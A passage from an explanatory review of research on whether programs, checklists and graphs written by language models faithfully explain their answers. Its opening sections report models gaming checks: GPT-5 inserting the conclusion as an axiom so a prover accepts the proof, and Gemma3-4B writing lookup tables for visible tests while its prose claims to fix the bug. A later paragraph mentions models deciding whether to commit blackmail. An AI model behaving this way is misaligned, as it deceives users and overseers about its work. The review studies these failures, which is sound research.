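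When the models wrote the axioms and the proof together, they rarely forced a proof. Kim and colleagues told them to prove a specified answer, whether or not it was right, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases. This is considerably more reassuring than the GPT-4o result, although Kim and colleagues warn that their checks can miss subtle mistranslations.

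The results were worse when Kim and colleagues split the work in two. The model first wrote the axioms, then received them back with an instruction to write the proof without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs, typically after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases they analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Software can catch added axioms by comparing the two sets, but it can't catch premises that the model mistranslated from the start, as DeepSeek-R1 did.

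In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals *in Tokyo*, and the conclusion is that it won the most at *the last summer Olympics*. A proper proof needs a rule connecting the place to the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, after writing in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial", and correctly answered True. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 answered "Uncertain", which was wrong, because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate. Fixed code that took the answer from Lean's result would have reported True for both models, which would have been correct but would have hidden the problem with GPT-5's proof.

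### When the code reveals more than the prose

Most of these examples count against treating a program as an explanation, but a program can still reveal more than the prose that comes with it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, to repair faulty programs. The model saw the faulty code and some tests, reasoned in prose and then wrote a corrected version. Training rewarded it for passing the tests it could see.

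The model learned to cheat by writing lookup tables that recognised each visible test and returned the expected result, although the prompt told it not to. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and its prose almost never mentioned the tables. One task was to check whether a small pattern appears in a larger grid. The prose repeatedly described the old code as failing on cases such as an empty list, and recommended sliding a window across the grid. The new code instead compared the input with the eight visible tests and returned "Yes" or "No" accordingly.

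Anyone reading the code would have seen the table immediately, even though the model's prose gave the impression that it was fixing the bug. Jia and colleagues could detect the tables automatically with simple pattern matching. The user had asked for code, so what mattered most was what it would do when run, and the code shows that completely. It shows less about why the model wrote it. No line mentions the reward for passing tests, although a table of test inputs makes that easy to guess. The red-cube program is much harder to see through because it looks like a genuine search.

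Jia and colleagues then tried four changes to the training method, none of which stopped the cheating. The most consistently helpful change let only the reasoning text, not the prompt or the final code, directly update the model's parameters. With this change, the model usually wrote the lookup table in its reasoning as well as in its code. Two others also helped, though less consistently, and one did not. The results were similar for a version of the model three times the size.

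## If the model states the answer itself, does it follow its own program?

Some of the methods described earlier, such as FLARE and CodeAdapt, leave the last step to the model. No software ensures that the model's answer follows from the earlier steps, so testing whether the answer depends on them requires an intervention.

### Changing one item on a checklist

Somov and colleagues tested this on tasks where a fixed rule, `C`, turns any structure `M` that the model writes into exactly one answer. In one task, RiceChem, the model grades students' chemistry answers. `M` is a checklist with each item marked True or False, and `C` counts the items marked True. If someone edits the checklist to make `M*`, the grade that follows from it is `C(M*)`, whatever the student wrote.

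In one example, a student explains why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, marked seven of the eight checklist items True and gave a grade of 7.0. The researchers changed one of the seven to False. They then showed the model the same question and student answer, with the edited checklist placed as if the model had just written it, and had it fill in only the grade. It wrote 6.0, the correct grade for the edited checklist.

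If `Y` is the model's original answer and `Y*` is its answer after the edit, the three scores are:

```
F_ID     = share of questions where C(M)  = Y
F_OOD    = share of questions where C(M*) = Y*
F_strong = share of questions where both hold
```

The abbreviations stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, because the model wrote `M` itself but might never have written `M*`. The silicon example counts towards all three scores. If the model had repeated 7.0 after the edit, the example would have counted only towards F_ID.

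When the model's own checklist was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one. Qwen3 8B had given another student 6.0 for an answer worth 2, but it wrote 2.0 after the checklist was corrected.

### Twelve models and four tasks

The latest version of the paper covers twelve open models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and three tasks besides RiceChem. In AVeriTeC, the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim and then gives a verdict. In TabFact, it writes a query to check a statement against a table. In CRUXEval, it imitates Python, writing out the value of each variable as a short function runs and then the function's output. The averages over the twelve models are:

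| Average (%) | F_ID | F_OOD | F_strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (checklist) | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| AVeriTeC (yes-or-no questions) | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| TabFact (table query) | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| CRUXEval (execution trace) | 46 | 30 | 23 |

A drop from F_ID to F_OOD is better evidence that a model is ignoring edits to its program than the difference between F_ID and F_strong, which Somov and colleagues treat as the sign of unfaithfulness. Their test seems too harsh, because F_strong can never be higher than F_ID and ordinary slips lower it. On RiceChem, Qwen3 32B scored 85% on F_ID, 86% on F_OOD and 75% on F_strong. It followed edited checklists about as often as its own, so the ten-point difference between F_ID and F_strong probably means only that it miscounted on different questions each time.

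By that standard, the clearest failure is on CRUXEval. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time, but one that matched an edited trace only 17% of the time. The smallest Qwen model scored 26% on both. Somov and colleagues suggest that a model good enough at code can work out the output directly from the function and its input, without the trace. Size doesn't fully explain the drop, though, since Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 60% to 47%.

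AVeriTeC also offers an easy way around the structure. The models averaged 82% there with no checklist at all, and about 60% with one.

Some of the low scores may have nothing to do with faithfulness. When the researchers told Qwen3 235B to treat its AVeriTeC checklist as the ultimate truth, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Guessing between the two possible verdicts would get about half right, so the model had most likely stopped giving verdicts in a form the scoring code could read. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) counts unreadable answers as failures to follow the edit, and finds a smaller effect when it leaves them out.

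Models generally followed edits that broke a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. The repairs were all on questions where the model had already gone wrong, which are probably harder, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the type of edit. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection* avoids this problem by making the same kind of edit for every question and recording separately whether the model originally got it right. It also makes placebo edits, which shouldn't change the answer.

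### Letting a tool make the decision

In a second experiment, eight of the models passed the checklist, query or trace to a tool instead of stating the answer themselves. The tool applied `C`, and its output became the answer. The difference between F_ID and F_strong fell below three points in most cases. The main exceptions were on RiceChem, where two of the smallest models had trouble copying the checklist into the tool call.

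Somov and colleagues conclude that many of the earlier failures came from the difficulty of applying `C` unaided, although they think the large Qwen models did bypass their traces on CRUXEval. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because a tool that does the calculation for the model also stops the model from stating a different answer. The experiment then tests only whether the model copies the structure it was given.

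The tool also made the answers less accurate on three of the four tasks. On TabFact, average accuracy fell from 49% to 28%. The models' stated verdicts had been right more often than their queries, so a model that departed from a bad query often gave a better answer. With the tool, the query fully explains the verdict, but the model can no longer depart from a bad query.

Somov and colleagues also trained two models on pairs of answers to edited structures, teaching them to prefer the answer that followed the edit. For Qwen3 8B, F_strong on RiceChem rose from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, the same model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92% but its F_strong stayed at about 30%, so it became much better at the task without becoming more responsive to edits.

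### Rewarding answers that match the graph

A team that includes Somov has since built this kind of training into a whole method. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, train models to write their reasoning as a graph of calculations. Their four models are Gemma 2 2B, Falcon 3 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. One of their examples is a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. In a more compact notation than theirs, a graph for it could be:

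```
april_clips = 48
divisor     = 2
may_clips   = div(april_clips, divisor)
total       = add(april_clips, may_clips)
ANSWER: 72
```

The graph holds the numbers from the question and the operations on them, but no results. In the main experiments, software executes the graph and takes the value of the last node as the answer, much as in PAL. In the faithfulness experiments, the model also writes the `ANSWER` line itself, so its answer can be compared with the result of executing the graph.

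Training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate example graphs. For the arithmetic tasks, GPT-4o wrote these, and the researchers checked that each one reached the right answer and ended in an operation. The second requirement rules out a graph that merely contains the answer, like the earlier program that only printed 7.2. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model writes sixteen outputs for each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards for arithmetic are:

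| Reward | What it checks | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Style | The graph is in the required format | 2, or −2 if not |
| Correctness | The executed graph gives the right answer | 3, less for near misses, down to −2 |
| Overlap | The graph contains the same values as the example graph | 1 for each shared value |
| Answer | The stated answer is right | 3, or −0.5 if wrong |
| Faithfulness | The stated answer equals the graph's result | 3, or −0.5 if they differ |

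(For tasks where the graph is a proof, scores for choosing the right facts and connecting them correctly replace the correctness and overlap rewards.)

A model earns the faithfulness reward when the two values agree, even if both are wrong. The reward doesn't depend on how they came to agree, so the model could calculate the answer from the graph, or choose an answer first and write a graph to fit it.

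When software executed the graphs, this training gave higher average accuracy than training on prose for every task except MATH, the set of competition problems. On MATH, the graphs were right 19% of the time, while models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in prose scored 61%. On iGSM, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems, the graphs were more accurate and much shorter. Qwen3 4B wrote 233 tokens on average, compared with 1,423 for the prose version.

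Senatorov and colleagues then edited the graphs and measured F_strong:

| Average F_strong (%) | Prompting only | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGSM | 2.1 | 44.0 | 48.2 |
| MATH | 1.7 | 21.4 | 40.2 |
| ProofWriter (logic, True or False) | 28.8 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| GSM8k+ (redefined arithmetic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement on iGSM and ProofWriter. The biggest gain from reinforcement learning is on MATH, where Llama's F_ID rose from 35% to 88% but its F_OOD rose only from 45% to 47%. Qwen's F_OOD also rose by two points. On iGSM, Llama's F_OOD fell slightly. Reinforcement learning therefore made these two models much better at agreeing with their own graphs, which the reward encouraged, but hardly any better at following an edited one. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that edits change the answer more reliably after reinforcement learning,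 but these numbers only weakly support that conclusion.

Closer agreement between stated answers and graphs can also come mostly from the stated answers getting worse. On MATH, training raised the accuracy of Qwen's graphs from 14% to 29% but lowered that of its stated answers from 89% to 30%. On iGSM, both improved, the graphs from 5% to 68% and the stated answers from 57% to 68%.

Similar accuracies also do not mean that the graph's result and the stated answer match on each question. Qwen's F_ID on MATH was 69% after training, so nearly a third of its stated answers still differed from the graph's result.

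### When the plus sign changes its meaning

GSM8k+ is a version of GSM8K that redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division differently for each question and states the new definitions in the prompt. For example, the plus sign might mean "add the two numbers and subtract 2". If that were the only change in Natalia's problem, the same graph would give 70 instead of 72. Senatorov and colleagues redefined the operations because their models had probably seen the original questions and answers in training.

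After both stages of training, 44.29% of Qwen3 4B's graphs gave the right answer under the new definitions, but only 0.20% of its stated answers were right. 42.0% of the stated answers matched the original GSM8K solutions. For Natalia's problem, the model would write a graph that gives 70 and then state 72, the original answer. The other three models' stated answers were also almost never right under the new definitions.

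The rewards should have discouraged this. When the graph is correct, an output that states the wrong answer gets seven points less than one that states the right answer, because it loses both the answer reward and the faithfulness reward. But reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. After the imitation stage, Qwen's answer matched its graph on 0.58% of questions, so there was probably very little agreement to reward.

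Senatorov and colleagues think the model recalls memorised answers without using the graph. Their evidence comes from a test that looks for signs of memorisation in how easily a model predicts a text. The test flagged 28.2% of the original GSM8K questions for Qwen, compared with 1.3% for an older model whose training data predates GSM8K. It flagged none of the GSM8k+ questions.

But the model could get 72 without memorising it, by adding 48 and 24 in the ordinary way. It could even do so by working through its own graph and ignoring the new definitions. That would fit the numbers rather well, since a correct graph worked out with ordinary arithmetic gives the original solution, and 42.0% is close to 44.29%. The stated answer would then depend on the graph, but F_strong would still be zero because `C` uses the new definitions. Checking the answers given after edits against ordinary arithmetic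 would help to distinguish these explanations, since a recalled answer would stay at 72 while one calculated from the graph would change with it.

Memory also can't easily explain why training made Qwen less likely to state the right answer under the new definitions. Qwen had the same memory before training, when it stated the right answer 21% of the time. Its outputs tended to be longer before training, so perhaps they included some working that the graph format leaves out.

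Whichever explanation is right, Qwen's stated answer is almost never the graph's result. Executing the graph and ignoring the `ANSWER` line would give the correct answer 44.29% of the time.

### Copying the last line

An edit can also change an answer for a reason that has little to do with reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 3B complete worked solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. Errors in the first or middle third of a solution did not change accuracy, but errors in the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. This seems to show that the final steps of the reasoning matter most.

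The last third, however, contained the sentence "The answer is" followed by a number. When Garcia removed that sentence and kept the reasoning, errors in the last third cost only 4 points instead of 76. A further experiment varied the reasoning and the final sentence separately:

| Qwen 2.5 3B accuracy (%) | Final sentence right | Final sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | 100 | 40 |
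| Reasoning wrong | 95 | 2 |

The model mostly copied the final sentence, even though it could still solve many of the problems from the steps alone when there was no final sentence. A slightly larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% of the time when it came before the question.

Larger models copied less often. In the main tests, Qwen 2.5 7B followed the wrong final sentence every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 32B did so 1% of the time. Garcia didn't test the largest commercial models.

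Garcia presents this as a problem for tests like the one by Lanham and colleagues. But in that test, the models wrote the rest of the chain of thought themselves after the inserted mistake, so they couldn't copy the old final sentence. The problem mainly affects tests that edit a finished solution. For such tests, Garcia recommends checking whether the model can answer from the question alone, noting where the solution states its answer, and inserting errors into each part in turn.

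The problem mostly doesn't affect the tests with checklists and graphs. A RiceChem checklist contains no grade, and the operations in an arithmetic graph have no values attached, so the model has to work something out. The TabFact test is less clear because every query ends in "=True" or "=False", and the model must write True or False directly after it. A model that copied the last word of the query would sometimes seem to follow an edit and sometimes seem to ignore one.

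### Edits that look like mistakes

One of the CRUXEval examples is a function that adds 1 to its input, stores the result as `y` and returns `y` times 2. For an input of 3, the correct trace has `y = 4` and the output is 8. Somov and colleagues change the trace to `y = 7`, which makes the expected answer 14. But the prompt still includes the function, which contradicts the altered trace. A model that answers 8 is scored as unfaithful, even though Python would also return 8.

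Whether that is a fault depends on where the edit came from. A teacher who changes a checklist item wants the grade to change, but a programmer with a corrupted trace would rather have the right output. The researchers told the models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should give it priority. With the strongest wording, Qwen3 32B's F_OOD on AVeriTeC rose from 60% to 84%, but Qwen3 8B's fell from 41% to 28%. On CRUXEval, the instruction raised Qwen3 8B's F_OOD only from 35% to 37%.

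Edits that don't fit their surroundings can also make a model's reasoning look less important than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models deciding whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning had little effect on the decision, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacing a sentence with one the model itself had generated at the same point had a much larger effect. Models can sometimes tell that text in their own turn isn't theirs, and Wang and Mahajan's *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they often return to their usual answer without mentioning it.

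An edit test therefore measures what a model does when its written steps disagree with the question, which they usually don't. A model that rejects `y = 7` may still have used `y = 4` to reach 8 the first time. Garcia found something like this in Qwen 2.5 3B. Of the problems that the model eventually solved by writing its own solutions, it answered fewer than 4% correctly when it had to answer after the first step, so it needed the later steps. Yet when Garcia changed the final sentence of solutions the model had written, it followed the wrong answer 69% of the time.

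## How do visual programs and toolchains answer questions about images?

Python has no built-in way to find a cup in a photograph, so a program that answers questions about images has to call neural networks for steps like that. Researchers call such a program a visual program, and the parts it can call are its modules. Even when the program's output is used directly as the answer, some of the steps that produced it happened inside networks that nobody can read.

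Splitting a visual question among modules predates today's language models. In 2016 Jacob Andreas and colleagues published neural module networks, in which each module is a small neural network meant for one job, such as finding an object or comparing two quantities. A parser analyses the question's grammar to determine how to connect the modules. For "Are there more cups than plates?", the result might be `compare(count(find[cup]), count(find[plate]))`. The connected modules then learn together from questions paired with the right answers.

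This training includes no labels for where the cups are, so `find[cup]` can pick out anything that helps the later modules answer correctly. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) note in *ViperGPT* that modules trained this way often didn't do the jobs they were meant for. The newer visual programs use ready-made models, such as object detectors, that already do one job reasonably well, and leave counting and comparing to ordinary code.

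### One question, line by line

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, built a system called VisProg, in which GPT-3 writes the program. The prompt contains up to 24 questions, each with a program that a person wrote. A program for the cups question, in the style of those examples, could be:

```
BOX0=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='cup')
BOX1=Loc(image=IMAGE, object='plate')
ANSWER0=Count(bbox=BOX0)
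ANSWER1=Count(bbox=BOX1)
ANSWER2=Eval("'yes' if {ANSWER0} > {ANSWER1} else 'no'")
RESULT=ANSWER2
```

`Loc` is an object detector that returns a box for each object it finds, `Count` counts the boxes, and `Eval` evaluates a Python expression. VisProg's interpreter runs the program line by line. For each line, it looks up the inputs in a table of stored variables, calls the module, and stores the result in the table under the name on the left.

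Suppose the photograph shows three cups and three plates, but a napkin covers most of one plate. The run might go like this, with each box given by its left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels:

| Variable | Stored value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| `BOX0` | (52, 210, 118, 290), (240, 195, 301, 280), (455, 220, 520, 305) | Detector |
| `BOX1` | (130, 240, 235, 330), (310, 250, 440, 345) | Detector |
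| `ANSWER0` | 3 | Ordinary code |
| `ANSWER1` | 2 | Ordinary code |
| `ANSWER2` | yes | Ordinary code |

The right answer is no, because there are as many plates as cups. Someone who read only the program would find nothing wrong with it. But each VisProg module also produces a piece of HTML that displays its inputs and outputs, and the interpreter joins these into a web page. On that page the reader would see the photograph with its boxes and could notice the plate that doesn't have one. (Gupta and Kembhavi also used these pages to correct mistakes.)

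The page doesn't show why the detector missed the plate. A detector typically scores many possible boxes and keeps the best ones, so the covered plate's box may have scored just below the cut-off, or the detector may have had no suitable box for it. The stored values would be the same in both cases. They also don't show why the detector treated the other objects as cups. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the detector had mistaken a saucer for a third plate, the program would have returned the right answer from the wrong boxes.

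Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, point out that VisProg stores only the top prediction of each vision model. Their method keeps the probabilities. When a program crops the image to an object and then asks a question about the crop, they add up the chances over all the possible boxes:

```
P(answer) = sum over boxes k of P(box k) * P(answer, given box k)
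```

For example, the detector might give one box a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. A second model then gives red 0.55 and orange 0.45 for the first box, and red 0.1 and orange 0.9 for the second. VisProg would use only the first box and answer red. Summing over both boxes, weighted by their probabilities, gives orange 0.63 and red 0.37.

Wan and colleagues use this sum to train the vision models, which caused most of the errors they observed, with only the correct final answers as supervision. With one vision model, accuracy on GQA, a set of multi-step questions, rose from 51.0% to 54.7%. However, this brings back a weakness of neural module networks, since rewarding only the final answer could teach a detector to choose boxes that lead to the right answer even if they mark the wrong objects.

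### The program's author has not seen the picture

GPT-3 writes a VisProg program from the question alone. Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Visual Programming*, write this arrangement as two functions, where `Q` is the question, `P` the program, `I` the image and `A` the answer:

```
P = g(Q)       # the language model writes the program
A = h(P, I)    # the executor runs it on the image
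```

GPT-3 has no access to the photograph, so it can't count the cups first and then write a program to match. This removes one of the main worries about programs of thought. GPT-3 could still guess the answer from the wording of the question, or pass the whole question to `Vqa`, a module that answers questions about images, much as Codex passed a whole claim to `Verify`.

Writing a program without seeing the image has its own problems, although a reader can often spot them. Gupta and Kembhavi describe a question about whether a small truck is to the left or the right of some people wearing helmets. VisProg finds the people, crops the image to the area on their left, and checks whether it contains a small truck. It answers "left" if it does and "right" otherwise. The program never checks the area on the right, so it would also answer "right" if there were no truck.

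VisProg's programs added little accuracy on GQA. Its question-answering module scored 47.8% by itself, while the full system scored 48.2% with examples chosen at random and 50.0% with a hand-picked set. The best result, 50.5%, came from a majority vote over five programs.

### Python with loops and conditions

ViperGPT gives Codex a description of some Python functions for handling images, including their inputs and outputs but not their code. Codex then writes an ordinary Python function. Asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, Codex wrote a program that finds the muffins and the children and divides the number of muffins by the number of children. When run, the program found 8 muffins and 2 children and returned 4. Anyone who knows Python can tell from the code that the division rounds down, so 9 muffins would also give 4.

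VisProg runs every line once, whereas Python can repeat a step or skip it depending on what the modules return. For "Does every plate have a cup next to it?", a program using ViperGPT's functions could be:

```python
def execute_command(image):
    picture = ImagePatch(image)
    cups = picture.find("cup")
    for plate in picture.find("plate"):
        if all(distance(plate, cup) > 50 for cup in cups):
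            return "no"
    return "yes"
```

The program checks the plates one at a time and stops at the first one with no cup within 50 pixels. A fixed list of steps could do this only if the number of plates were known in advance. A reader therefore needs the trace as well as the code to know which plates the program checked. It is also easy to miss that the model had to define "next to" as within 50 pixels without any information about how large the plates would be in the picture.

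Surís and colleagues say their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction", and that the intermediate values are a "fully faithful interpretation" of how the model reached its answer. Lyu and colleagues made nearly the same claim about text, and both claims hold for the execution of the code. Here, Python did combine the modules' outputs as the code describes. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens inside `find`, and it covers even less of the process when a module does something harder than finding objects.

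In one ViperGPT example, the question about a photograph of two cars is what the founder of one brand would say to the founder of the other. The program identifies the brands, queries GPT-3 for their founders, and then queries it again for what the first founder would say to the second. In GPT-3's reply, Ferruccio Lamborghini is honoured to have been Enzo Ferrari's rival. The trace shows where the founders' names came from, but not how GPT-3 composed the reply.

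Ge and colleagues add a function that has the language model write a new program for part of the question while the first program runs. The trace then becomes a tree of programs, up to ten levels deep. Each program is shorter and probably easier to check, but accuracy on GQA was only slightly higher, at 45.6% compared with 44.6% in their own run of ViperGPT.

### Toolchains

In toolchains such as Chameleon and HuggingGPT, both from 2023, the language model plans which tools to use without writing a full program. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT divides a request into tasks, identifies which tasks depend on the results of others, and chooses a model for each from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Software then runs the models, and ChatGPT writes a reply based on the results.

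For the cups question, the plan might contain only one task, object detection. The detector would return three boxes labelled "cup" and two labelled "plate", and ChatGPT would read the list and reply that there are more cups. In the VisProg program, a reader can point to the line that tests whether 3 is greater than 2, but this plan has no line that counts or compares, so both steps happen inside ChatGPT as it writes the answer.

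Chameleon's planner chooses a sequence of modules from a list. For a science question with a diagram, it might choose one that reads the text in the image, one that retrieves background knowledge, one that writes a solution and one that extracts the answer. Each module can use what the earlier ones produced. The module that writes the solution is a language model reasoning in prose, so the plan shows when the reasoning happens but not the steps in that reasoning.

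A planned list like these tells a reader which tools ran, in what order and with what results. Unlike a program with loops and conditions, it doesn't give a rule for getting from those results to the answer. If the detector had returned a third plate, the VisProg program would certainly have answered no. ChatGPT probably would have too, but only an intervention could confirm it. (Some newer models have learned to crop and enlarge images for themselves.)

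### Keeping a program that works

The cups program would work just as well on another photograph. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, October 2026) takes advantage of this by using one program for a whole family of questions, such as mazes or jigsaw puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, writes a program, and software runs it on examples with known answers. Gemini then revises the program based on which answers were wrong and any error messages and intermediate images. This repeats many times.

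The system also looks for a simple rule to decide when to trust the program's answer. The rule accepts or rejects each example based on measurements that the program returns with its answer, such as how strongly a pattern repeats. The stricter of two standards requires the program to be right on at least 95% of the examples the rule accepts. Both standards require the rule to accept at least half of all examples.

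Software runs the stored program on each new question. If the rule accepts the run, the program's output becomes the answer. If not, an ordinary agent with image tools answers without seeing that output. For families without a good enough program, the agent gets written advice based on earlier attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 2,960 questions from 69 families in four benchmarks. The table gives the average over the benchmarks:

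| Accuracy (%) | Agent with image tools | VisualCoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.7 | 63.7 |

The best competing method scored 71.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53.8% with Flash-Lite. The two models that scored lowest on their own gained the most, which makes sense because Gemini Pro's stored programs answer many of the questions for them.

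The gains are uneven. With Gemini Pro, accuracy on jigsaw puzzles rose from 5% to 95%. On another puzzle family, with 17 puzzles, it fell from 52.9% to 23.5%, because the stored program answered all 17 and was right less often than the agent had been.

Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini Pro the same programs in other forms, on two of the benchmarks:

| Accuracy (%) | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
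| Agent without the programs | 62.9 | 37.2 |
| Program rewritten as instructions in prose | 69.4 | 44.4 |
| Program as code the agent can call | 73.2 | 44.9 |
| Program's result shown to the model, which then answers | 75.5 | 45.5 |
| Program's result used as the answer | 76.3 | 47.1 |

The prose version did worst on both, probably because the agent had to carry out the procedure again for each picture. The agent didn't always use the code when it was available. On one family, involving clocks in mirrors, it called the program on only 10% of the questions.

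The last two rows differ only in the answer-reading step. On TIR-Bench, Gemini received the program's result for 268 questions. It changed ten right answers to wrong ones and corrected four wrong ones. On MIRA, out of 71 questions, it changed seven right answers to wrong ones and corrected one. These numbers are small and come from a single run, but they directly measure the errors a model can introduce when it has the program's result and still states the answer itself.

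These programs are also harder to fake than the ones Stein and colleagues examined, which often hard-coded the answer. Gemini finishes a VisualCoding program before it receives the test picture, so it can't hard-code that picture's answer. Some of the work can still be hidden, because a program may call a model for part of the task, as the programs for reading text in images do.

### Turning traces back into prose

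Running a visual program is slow because it needs several models. In *Visual Program Distillation*, Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023) found that writing and running a program took 8.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.8 seconds for a single vision-language model to answer. They therefore used programs to produce training data for a vision-language model.

For each training question, a language model called PaLM-2 writes five programs, and software runs them all and keeps one that gives the right answer. PaLM-2 then rewrites its execution trace as prose. One question asks how many cars have their brake lights on. The trace, in shortened form, is:

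```
find "car"                          3 boxes
car 1: "Are the brake lights on?"   yes
car 2: "Are the brake lights on?"   yes
car 3: "Are the brake lights on?"   no
output                              2
```

The prose version omits the third car. It gives the positions of the first two, describes their brake lights as on, and ends with a count of two. Choosing programs by their answers is also a weak check on their steps. If five programs each guessed independently on a question with two possible answers, at least one would be right 97% of the time.

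In *Fact*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024) edit the traces more heavily before using them in the same way. They remove branches of the program that didn't run, and keep only the final value of a variable that changes in a loop. A small model then looks for gaps between the sentences, and a larger one fills them. Finally, the researchers discard explanations that don't help other models reach the right answer.

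The resulting text is shorter, but it may describe things the program didn't do and leave out steps that affected the answer. In the program about cups next to plates, the answer is "yes" only if the test for a missing cup fails for every plate, so a rule that drops failed tests would remove all the evidence for that answer.

Even a perfect rewrite wouldn't carry the guarantee over to the trained model. Hu and colleagues train it on two tasks, with the loss (the error that training reduces) as their sum:

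```
L = L_label + L_rationale
```

The first term measures how well the model predicts the short answer when told to answer briefly. The second measures how well it predicts the prose when told to explain. *Fact* uses the same two terms. Neither term measures whether the answer follows from the prose, and the model can give the short answer without writing any prose. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the model writes it in a separate run. If the model explains first and then answers, the explanation is an ordinary chain of thought, and the answer may or may not depend on it. The model writes the coordinates in the explanation as text, though they may look like a detector's output.

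Training on this prose improved accuracy. On the harder counting questions in TallyQA, the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' largest model rose from 75.4% to 76.6%. With the much smaller OpenFlamingo, Gao and colleagues measured 61.8% after training without explanations, 62.5% with Hu and colleagues' method, and 65.7% with their own. But these gains don't show that the explanations are faithful, because learning to write about positions could improve a model's counting without making its explanations accurate.

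Hu and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations. Among answers with explanations, raters judged 87.2% of the explanations factually correct and 97.8% consistent, meaning that each step followed from the ones before. The paper concludes that its training makes answers "more faithful and consistent". But the raters compared the text with the picture, so their ratings measure accuracy and plausibility rather than faithfulness.

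One of the rated answers was about a picture of three buses, one of them yellow and partly hidden. The model wrote that there were two buses and neither was yellow, so there were no yellow buses. Hu and colleagues say this reveals that the model made the mistake because it missed the hidden bus, which is quite likely. If a visual program had given the same answer, its trace would show whether the detector had returned two boxes or three.

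## Do the parts of a visual program do what their names say?

Anyone who sees `find("dog")` in a program will naturally assume that this step finds the dogs. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested that assumption on neural module networks, the older systems whose modules learn together from questions and right answers. In their image task, called NLVR2, a network receives two photographs and a sentence and has to decide whether the sentence is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program is:

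```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

In one example, the network correctly answered that the sentence was false, but `find` had missed one of the dogs. A reader of the program would have believed that the network had found every dog, picked out the black ones and compared the two counts.

### Scoring each module

Subramanian and colleagues gave the networks correct programs, so that mistakes in writing a program couldn't affect the scores. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should return. A separate detector proposed candidate boxes, and each module gave every candidate a probability. A candidate counted as selected if its probability was above 0.5, and as correct if it overlapped enough with an expert's box.

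The F1 score combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. It runs from 0 to 1, but perfect modules would have averaged only 0.89 because the detector's boxes didn't always fit the objects.

| Network | Answer accuracy (%) | F1, all modules | F1, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Counter that only adds probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
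| Counter that also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Same, with words read in isolation | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Same, with practice on labelled boxes | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The most accurate network had the least faithful modules. In one case, its `find` module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet `count` returned the right number, three. This flexible counter received visual information about each box as well as its probability, so it could identify the right boxes itself. The simpler counters received no visual information and depended on `find` to select the right boxes.

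Reading words in isolation deals with a different leak. These networks normally process the whole sentence at once, so the internal representation of "llamas" can also carry information about "eating". In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was in effect searching for llamas that were eating. It found them once the researchers removed the other words from its input. The last change was to train `find` and `filter` beforehand on simple questions, such as "Are there any red cars?", labelled with the correct boxes.

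A module can score low because it does its own job badly, rather than because it does a different job. In an improved network, `find` scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, which are rare in the data, so it was probably just bad at finding them. But replacing `count` more than doubled the score of `find` without giving it any new labels, which suggests that much of the original problem came from `count` doing the job of `find`.

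Subramanian and colleagues also tested networks that answer questions about a passage of text. Annotators marked the words that each module should select for 215 questions, and the score measured how much probability the module gave to those words:

```
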